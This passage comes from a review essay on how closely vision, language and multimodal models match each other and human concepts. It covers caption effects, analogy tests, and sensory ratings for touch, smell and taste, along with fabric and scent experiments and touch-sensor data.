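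The largest collection came from a different source, and poor captions could have contributed to the drop. Two language models that read the same poor caption can still agree with each other. However, detailed captions didn't close the gap. Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, and the match stopped improving at around 100 to 250 words. Measured by RSA, the match reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two vision models.

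The researchers conclude that vision and language models share coarse structure but organise fine details differently. This fits poorly with one of their own results, in which agreement between vision and language models within single ImageNet classes was 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision models. The share was lower across all the photographs. The difference therefore can't lie only in how models arrange things of the same kind.

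They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the original upward trend when ability was measured by reasoning and general knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found a clearer trend with better captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between overlap and scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a model shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length.

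With the better captions, the overlap between separately trained vision and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. This was higher than the overlap between CLIP's image and text networks, which were trained together. Joint training is evidently not necessary for this much agreement and does not guarantee more. But Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so their scores may also mostly reflect broad groups.

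Captions affect overlap scores, so it is hard to interpret a score as a property of the models alone. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the more general point that a model's vectors depend on the data researchers feed it as well as on what it has learned.

### What the two kinds of model share

He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, altered photographs and captions to find out what the match between text and vision models depends on. They measured the match by using a regression to predict one model's vectors from the other's, rather than by counting neighbours. Predictions were best in the middle and late layers, where the models represent more than raw pixels and individual words.

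Removing the background from a photograph made the predictions worse, and removing the main objects made them worse still. Scrambling the words of a caption made its vector much harder to predict from the photograph. But turning photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees did not noticeably worsen the predictions.

He and colleagues take this as evidence that the models share meaning rather than appearance. The result for grey photographs is a reason for caution about human-like concepts, because the match between vision and language models hardly seems to depend on colour, the human dimension that text-only models most often miss. The choice of vision model may be partly responsible, because it was trained to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same photograph.

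The same study compared the models with human judgements, using data from people who had chosen which of two computer-generated images they preferred for the same written prompt. For every pair of models, the preferred images matched their prompts better than the rejected ones, although neither model had trained on images paired with text. For captions, the researchers used CLIP's scores as a stand-in for human preferences and found a similar pattern.

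This shows that the shared structure contains something people care about, but preferring an image isn't the same as judging similarity. People may reject an image because it is distorted or leaves out something in the prompt, and either problem could also make its vector harder to predict. The result doesn't show that the models would match people's judgments about whether a lemon is more like a lime or a tennis ball.

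### Asking a text-only model to see

How closely a text-only model matches a vision model also depends on what the text-only model is doing. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025), text-only Qwen3 models received a caption and an instruction to imagine seeing or hearing what it described. (Isola also helped propose the platonic hypothesis.) Each model then wrote a 128-token continuation, and the researchers averaged its activations over those tokens.

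Telling the model to see made its neighbours overlap more with those of a vision model and less with those of an audio model. Telling it to hear had the opposite effect. Larger models had higher overlap when given the matching instruction.

The caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" shows how this can happen. Without an instruction, the model wrote about where the dish is eaten, and the caption's neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When asked to see the dish, the model described fried rice, omelette and toppings, and the caption's neighbours became other foods.

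The instruction increased the overlap only through the text the model wrote. When the researchers took activations from the caption and instruction alone, adding the instruction lowered the overlap. Removing sensory words from the continuations also lowered it. Adding ten random visual words to the captions lowered it too, so the descriptions had to fit the thing described.

The model may have just written a better caption, which is a simpler explanation than imagined perception. Huh and colleagues had already found that more detailed captions increase the match with vision models. Either way, the visual information must have come from the model's training text, which supports the view that text-only models contain more information about appearance than is evident from their usual vectors. Unlike the self-distillation experiment with shapes, this method doesn't change the model's parameters,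 so any gain disappears when the instruction is removed.

When Qwen3 14B answered questions about images from captions alone, telling it to imagine seeing the scene raised its overall score only slightly, from 64.8 to 67.1.

### Analogies that pictures don't contain

More text would not produce full convergence if the two kinds of data have different structures to begin with. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, make this argument using analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". In vectors, the analogy holds if

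queen − king + man ≈ woman

The researchers collected about five to ten pictures for each of 746 concepts and averaged their vectors. They then tested 15,455 analogies, counting a success if the right answer was among the ten concepts nearest to the calculated point. Every text model succeeded on more than 75% of the analogies, while every vision model succeeded on fewer than 45%.

If an analogy holds exactly in one space but not in the other, no linear map can turn every concept's vector in the first space into its vector in the second. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the mismatch comes from the data, so scaling up will not remove it.

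However, the analogies came from a dataset designed for word vectors, and many concern relations that pictures don't show, such as which city is a country's capital. The test shows that text contains some relations that pictures don't, but it can't measure how much visual structure is missing from text, which is what would limit a text-only model. Analogies based on colour or texture might favour the vision models.

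The researchers also compared similarities directly. Two photographs of city streets had a similarity of 0.96, while their captions had a similarity of 0.44 because one was about red double-decker buses and the other about an old building with a spire. Across the dataset, similarities typically differed about three times as much between a vision model and a text model as between two models of the same kind.

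That ratio is weak evidence because it depends on which models are the baseline. The two vision models were different sizes of DINOv3, and the two text models were also closely related. Gideoni and colleagues also compared DINOv3 with CLIP's image network. Both were given photographs, yet they differed about three times as much as DINOv3 and the text model did. One model's similarity scores can span a wider range than another's, and this measure treats that as disagreement.

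Their last experiment tests whether links between words and images extend to new concepts. They trained LLaVA, a vision-language model, without any image-text pairs for certain concepts, such as pizza and umbrella, that its vision and language parts had already learned separately. The model named these concepts in 21.5% of test photographs, compared with 87.3% after training on the full data. If the two parts had the same structure, learning to connect the other concepts should have connected these too. The 21.5% score suggests that some of the structure carries over.

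Training on paired images and text supplies the missing links between them. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) took the vision-language model Gemma 3 4B's vector for a word and adjusted an image until its vector pointed in the same direction. Even when they used vectors from Gemma's first layer, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the resulting animal images when told to expect an animal. But training can produce this alignment by moving image vectors towards word vectors, without changing how similar the word vectors are to each other.

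### Agreement between models and agreement with people

Even complete convergence between vision and language models wouldn't make either human-like. In the earlier example with a strawberry, a fire engine and a banana, two models that both lacked the "red" dimension would match each other perfectly but still have a rank correlation of 0 with people.

Models may also share distinctions that people don't make. Most people wouldn't notice the difference between two similar species of brown bird, but a language model can learn from field guides that they are separate species, and a vision model can learn from thousands of labelled photographs to tell them apart.

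Partial agreement guarantees even less. If a text model's similarities have a correlation of r₁ with a vision model's, and the vision model's have a correlation of r₂ with people's, the text model's correlation with people could be as low as

r₁r₂ − √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

If the text model and people each have a correlation of 0.7 with the vision model, their correlation with each other could be as low as 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, because they could resemble the vision model in different respects.

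Vision models are a doubtful standard for how human-like a language model's concepts are. In Du and colleagues' odd-one-out study, networks trained only on images matched people less well than GPT-3.5 did. A language model that became more like those networks might become less human-like overall, even while gaining some of the information about colour and texture it lacked.

Huh and colleagues cite studies in which neural networks resemble brains as further support for a shared structure. López-Cardona and colleagues treat the idea that brains share this structure as a separate assumption. They expect the factors that make models converge to also bring them closer to brains only if that assumption holds. Researchers could test the equivalent assumption for concepts by comparing text models, vision models and people on the same objects, to see whether the objects that both kinds of model place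 close together are also the ones people choose as similar.

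## Touch, smell, taste and action

Even if text and vision models converged completely, neither would have any data from touch, smell or taste. Most vision-language models learn only from images and text, so any information they have about weight, flavour or movement must come from words or visible clues.

### What a photograph can show

A photograph of a hand holding a lemon shows the lemon's pitted skin and that a person can easily grip it, but not how heavy, cold or sour it is. People can fill these in from memory because they have held and eaten lemons. Similarly, a photograph of someone using a hammer shows the grip and the raised arm, but not the jolt when the hammer hits the nail.

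Models can use visible clues to texture. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, the dimensions recovered from GPT-4o's ratings of rock photographs correlated at 0.87 with people's dimension for grain and 0.73 with their dimension for texture. People had also judged photographs, so these results concern how rough the rocks look, not how they feel.

For *TouchBench*, Zeng, Kou and colleagues (2026) filmed five people handling objects and asked four vision-language models to compare pairs of clips, for instance to decide which of two bottles held more liquid. The models averaged 66.4% accuracy (guessing would give 50%) when the property was visible, as in a transparent bottle, and 49.8% when it was hidden, as in an opaque one. The gap was just as large on tasks that had both visible and hidden versions, so it wasn't simply due to harder tasks.

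After the researchers fine-tuned one of these models on similar clips, its score on hidden properties rose to 67.4% with video alone. They suspect it had learned indirect clues, such as the thickness of a bundle of stretched elastic bands. So images can help a model predict some properties that people normally find out by touch, as long as those properties tend to go with something visible.

Ratings of words show which senses overlap with sight. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) had native speakers of Mandarin rate words on the 11 Lancaster dimensions. Ratings for sight correlated at 0.48 with ratings for touch and at 0.35 with ratings for hand and arm actions. In the English ratings, sight and taste were almost unrelated. So if visual training makes a model better at telling visible things from invisible ones,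 we would expect its ratings to improve for touch, improve a little for hand and arm actions, and stay about the same for taste.

OpenAI's smaller models only partly fit this prediction. In the ratings that Lee and colleagues collected, the correlation with human ratings for touch rose from −0.10 with the text-only GPT-3.5 to 0.38 with GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images. The correlation for taste barely changed, from 0.39 to 0.40. But smell also improved, from 0.26 to 0.45, and sight did not. If images had caused the gain for touch, sight should have improved at least as much. The gain more likely came from using the rating scale better, because GPT-3.5 had rated most words as far too touchable.

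### Sensory ratings from word vectors

Text alone contains a good deal of information about the other senses. In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) trained a small neural network to predict a word's 11 Lancaster ratings from its vector, using 34,110 words and phrases, some of which they set aside for testing. With vectors from word2vec, GloVe or BERT, the network's typical error was about 0.6 points on the scale from 0 to 5. Always predicting the average rating gave an error of 0.8, and the network did better than this baseline on every dimension.

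Of the six senses, taste and smell had the smallest errors, and sight and hearing had the largest. Gupta and colleagues conclude that word co-occurrence captures taste and smell well.

Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Mandarin. They used vectors trained on Chinese web pages and news, and predicted the ratings of 2,859 words with ridge regression, which chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

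Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ|w|²

Here yᵢ is a word's human rating, xᵢ is its vector, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The rank correlation between predicted and human ratings averaged 0.62 across the 11 dimensions. It was highest for sight (0.78) and lowest for taste (0.39), with the five body parts in between. RSA on all the dimensions together gave 0.54.

The studies differ in language and method, but the choice of measure alone could reverse the order. Suppose people rate five words for taste, and a model predicts the ratings as follows (the numbers are invented):

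| | road | law | cloud | table | chilli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

The model correctly rates one word far above the other four, so its predictions account for 97% of the variation in the ratings. But it puts the other four in reverse order, so the rank correlation is 0. In the Mandarin data, over 80% of words had taste and smell ratings below 1. A model that predicts low numbers for such words can have small errors even if it ranks them badly. So the errors in the English data overstate how well models learn taste from text, and the rank correlations in the Mandarin data understate it.

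Chen and colleagues also measured the share of variation explained, which was fairly high for taste and smell. They attribute the low rank correlations partly to a weak signal in the vectors, which leads the penalty to pull every prediction towards the average. But predictions all near the average would explain little of the variation, so the skewed ratings are probably the main reason for the low correlations.

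The predictions still miss some of what makes a word distinctive. People rated "breakfast" highest for taste, at 4.5, followed by smell, mouth actions, and sight. The regression predicted 3.0 for taste and gave sight the highest rating.

### Invented words

Gupta and colleagues also tested their network on invented words, such as "crilollering", which it rated as strongly related to hearing. They showed 281 students seven of these words at a time and asked them to pick the three most related to a particular sense or body part. The network had rated three of the seven highly for that sense or body part. The table shows how closely the network's ratings matched how often students picked each word.

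| Dimension | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Inside the body | 0.73 |
| Hearing | 0.69 |
| Torso | 0.57 |
| Sight | 0.56 |
| Taste | 0.54 |
| Hand and arm | 0.43 |
| Touch, smell, head, mouth and throat, foot and leg | not significant |

Since an invented word has no meaning, the students and the network must both have relied on its spelling. Some English spellings are associated with a meaning, such as the "gl" in "glitter", "gleam" and "glow". An invented word may also resemble a real one. The lack of a clear result for touch and smell therefore suggests that the network and the students didn't share associations between spelling and these senses, but it is little evidence about whether word vectors contain information on how velvet feels. With only 28 invented words for each dimension, a correlation had to reach about 0.37 to count as significant, so the test may also have missed weaker relationships.

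### Teaching a model the ratings

If the information is already in a model, training on human ratings might bring it out. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-4o-mini in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* They trained one version on the Lancaster ratings of 2,358 English words across all 11 dimensions, a second on ratings of the Dutch translations for the six senses, and a third on multiple-choice questions about sensory knowledge.

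The researchers tested the models on 1,572 other words. The table gives the RSA correlation with people's ratings on all 11 dimensions in English and on the six senses in Dutch.

| | English words | Dutch words |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuned on English ratings | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuned on Dutch ratings | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Most of the gain carried over to the other language, and some carried over from the senses to movement. After training on the Dutch ratings, which didn't cover body parts, the model's RSA correlation for the five body parts rose from 0.11 to 0.35.

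Fine-tuning on English ratings brought the model closer to people on every dimension, and its correlation with people's ratings passed 0.8 on seven of the 11. For touch, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Taste had the lowest correlation after fine-tuning, at 0.56, up from 0.36. Wu, Conde and colleagues attribute the small gains for taste and smell to the narrow range of people's ratings, which gives the model less to learn from.

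Disagreement between people also limits these scores. In Lee and colleagues' data, the taste ratings of two groups of ten people correlated at 0.47. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of all 20 people's ratings would have a reliability of 0.64, so even a perfect model's expected correlation with that average would be only about √0.64 = 0.80. This is a rough guide because the two studies used different words, but a score of 0.56 seems to leave room for improvement. So does GPT-4's score of 0.47 for taste, even though it equalled the agreement between the two groups.

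The multiple-choice questions helped much less. On five of the 11 dimensions, including smell, the model trained on them rated words no better than the original did. For touch, it reached 0.53.

### Has the model acquired the dimension?

The fine-tuned model did more than memorise ratings, because it did well on words that were not in its training data. To rate a new word for touch, it had to use information it already had about that word. A small network can do much the same with old word vectors, so fine-tuning may mainly have trained GPT-4o-mini to turn existing information into ratings.

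The original model's scores support this view. Before fine-tuning, its ratings for sight correlated at −0.08 with people's. Lee and colleagues had obtained 0.33 from the same version of GPT-4o-mini, using the full instructions that people had received and averaging ten answers per word. Wu, Conde and colleagues asked one short question per dimension and took a single answer. The two studies also used different words, but a model whose score can change this much between tests may gain a lot just by learning how to interpret the question.

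Wu, Conde and colleagues instead argue that fine-tuning reorganised the model's representations. They found almost no relationship (−0.05) between how well the original and fine-tuned models did on each word, so the improvement was not uniform. But they measured only the models' answers, which could also have changed this way if the fine-tuned model used the rating scale differently. Researchers could test whether its concepts changed by examining its activations or giving it a task without ratings, such as choosing the odd one out by feel.

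A model could match the Lancaster ratings perfectly and still lack human-like knowledge of a sense, because the ratings don't record what an experience is like. Fine-tuning on them could bring a model's concept space closer to people's by teaching it how much taste matters to a concept, but it doesn't teach the model how one flavour differs from another.

### Fabrics that people could feel but not see

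Researchers can test finer distinctions by starting from what people feel or smell. In *TouchAI*, Zhong, Gatti and colleagues (2024) had 40 people reach into a closed box and compare two fabrics by touch. Given only the name of one fabric and the person's description of how the two differed, the AI system had to identify the other from a set of 20. If it guessed wrong, the person compared the target with the fabric it had guessed, and the system tried again, up to five times.

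The system used an OpenAI embedding model to convert a written description of each fabric into a vector. It added the vector for the person's words to the vector for the known fabric, then chose the fabric whose vector was nearest to the sum.

It succeeded in 18 of 80 tasks, or 22.5%, while random guessing would have succeeded 23.7% of the time. It identified silk satin all four times and never identified ten of the other fabrics, including denim and faux fur.

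The method may partly explain the low score. The vector for a description like "softer and thinner than this one" may mostly represent that the sentence is about texture, rather than the direction from rough fabrics to soft ones. People might also struggle to identify a fabric from a stranger's description, so we would need their score on the same task to judge the model's.

A second analysis avoids both problems. Zhong and colleagues compared people's ratings of how alike the fabrics felt, which covered 137 of the 190 possible pairs, with the distances between the model's vectors for the fabrics. The correlation was 0.44. On average, 30% of a fabric's three nearest neighbours were the same for people and the model, compared with about 16% by chance. When the researchers mapped both spaces and fitted one to the other, the fit was equivalent to a Procrustes R² of about 0.13.

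The model tended to group fabrics by what they were made of. People rated silk satin and viscose batiste as the most similar pair, although one is silk and the other is a manufactured fibre. How a fabric feels depends on its weave and finish as well as its material.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that text rarely mentions how things feel to the touch. In two collections often used for training, one from Wikipedia and one of novels, colour words were about 45 and 22 times as common, respectively, as words from the names of the fabrics in their study. But they counted the names of materials, not words for how things feel, such as "soft" and "rough", so the comparison doesn't show that people write less about touch than about colour.

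Photographs may not solve the problem. Zhong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which six vision-language models described how textiles feel. The models' descriptions differed from people's in wording and sentiment.

### Describing scents

Some of the same researchers repeated the experiment with 20 natural scents, such as rosemary, vanilla and cedarwood (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *Sniff AI*). A device released a scent, and people described it without naming it. An embedding model then had three chances to identify it. In a second task, people described how one scent differed from another, and the system had five chances.

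| | Scents identified | Most that random guessing would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| One scent, three guesses | 27.5% | 15% |
| Two scents compared, five guesses | 37.5% | 26% |

The last column is a simple calculation that assumes the system never repeats a guess. By that measure, the system did slightly better than chance with scents. The difference from the fabric result is interesting because the stored descriptions gave only each scent's source. The model must have used what it had learned from text to connect people's words with the plant names.

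The model identified lemon every time in the first task. In the second, it identified peppermint in seven of eight attempts, though peppermint made up about a fifth of all its guesses in that task. It never identified rosemary in either task. When one person described a green, fresh plant that might go in a stew or with chicken, the model guessed eucalyptus instead of rosemary. It correctly matched "intense masculine scent" with oakmoss, but that association probably comes from how people write about perfume.

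### Smells by name

Smell may be especially hard to learn from English text. *AromaGen* (2026) describes research showing that English has few words for smells. Even so, their use in ordinary text places them in a coherent space, organised mainly by how pleasant and how edible the smells are. Speakers of Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers on the Malay Peninsula, name smells as easily as colours. How much a model can learn about smell from text may therefore depend on the language.

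A model could distinguish pleasant smells from unpleasant ones, and foods from other things, and still misjudge how similar individual smells are. Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Odor Maps from the LLM-derived similarity scores*, using a well-known 1985 collection in which a large panel rated how well 146 descriptions fitted each of many odours. They calculated how much the ratings differed for each pair of 160 odours, and asked GPT-4o-mini to use the odours' names to judge how similar each pair smells.

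The two sets of judgements had a correlation of only 0.33. Many of the names were chemical terms, such as "beta-ionone", which most people couldn't match to a smell either. Both the human map and the model's map placed chemicals of the same type near each other, so the model may have relied partly on chemistry. The correlation is lower than the 0.54 GPT-3.5 reached for ten common flavours, but the lists differ too much for this to show that smell is harder than taste.

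Harada and colleagues also tested three sizes of Gemma 3 and found that larger models agreed more closely with people. This suggests that some of the gap exists because models haven't learned all the relevant information that text contains. The smallest Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters, is also the only one that doesn't accept images, but photographs probably couldn't teach a model what beta-ionone smells like.

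### Smells by molecule

Researchers can also give a model a substance's molecular structure, which is a better source of information about smell than photographs because molecules are what people detect. According to *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026), specialised networks trained to predict smells from molecules have reached human level. But these networks also learn from human descriptions of each smell.

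Without such training, molecular structure is not enough to capture how people judge smells. *Beyond Predictive Accuracy* (2026) compared general-purpose representations of molecules with people's ratings of smells on three attributes. The similarities in the human ratings were fairly reproducible, but the molecular representations matched them only weakly, so molecules with similar structures evidently need not smell alike. The representations also did not consistently do better than conventional chemical measurements.

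Both kinds of smell model have therefore been compared with people, but some studies use a language model's judgements in place of people's. *Learning Perceptual Geometry of Natural Odor Mixtures from LLM-Derived Descriptions* (2026) tested how well the ingredients of natural mixtures predict similarities between descriptions produced with a language model. Good agreement would mean the ingredients match what the model has learned about smells. Given Harada and colleagues' results, we can't assume this is close to what people smell.

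### Touch sensors

For touch, the equivalent of a molecule is a recording of pressure or vibration. The people in Zeng and colleagues' videos wore a glove with 132 pressure sensors and five that measured how far the fingers bent. The researchers summarised each recording in 34 numbers, such as peak force and contact area, and added these numbers to the question as text.

Adding these numbers to the video raised the four models' average score on hidden properties from 49.8% to 62.9%. The average was 68.7% with the numbers alone, so the video seems to have interfered. The researchers also trained a network to convert the glove's signals directly into vectors for the language model, much as a vision encoder does with images. After fine-tuning, this version scored 67.3%, no better than video alone at 67.4%, while the version with both video and the written numbers reached 73.1%.

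As with sound frequencies and colour codes, the models received measurements rather than sensations. A model can work out that the fuller bottle required more force without having a concept of heaviness like a person's. TouchBench also scores answers as right or wrong, so it doesn't show whether models and people would judge the same objects to be alike.

Zhong and colleagues describe a model that learns from touch more directly, using images from a touch sensor, photographs and written labels. It matched touch recordings to photographs with 79.5% accuracy, but to labels with only 36.7%. Another model had generated 90% of the labels, so the text may have added little human knowledge of how the materials feel. These scores also measure matching, not similarity to human concepts.

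*Language-Guided Multimodal Texture Authoring via Generative Models* (2026) comes closer to a test of a touch-based concept space. Its model learned only from touch signals, yet it placed soft foams near other yielding materials and grouped abrasive papers together. Its groups matched the labels of 100 textures almost perfectly (adjusted Rand index 0.97). But this mainly shows that the model can tell the materials apart. Two models could both separate foam, sandpaper and steel perfectly, yet differ in which two they place closest together. The researchers also studied how people perceive transitions between neighbouring textures, but this tests only small parts of the space against human judgement. A fuller comparison would use people's ratings of many pairs of materials, like those Zhong and colleagues collected for fabrics.

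### Data from robots

Vision-language-action models, which control robots, can receive data on the robot's own position and movement as well as images and instructions. They could learn that an egg needs a gentler grip than a hammer, which is closer to the motor side of concepts than anything in a photograph. This could matter because, in Xu, Peng and colleagues' study, language models' ratings matched people's least well on movement.

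However, a robot's success at a task doesn't measure how human-like its concepts are. A robot with a two-fingered gripper may handle a mug and a tennis ball in much the same way, while a person holds the mug by its handle and throws the ball. A model might also learn to control the gripper without changing how it processes the words "mug" and "ball", just as visual training often barely changes how a language model processes text. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same words before and after training on robot data, and comparing its ratings for the hands, feet and torso with people's.
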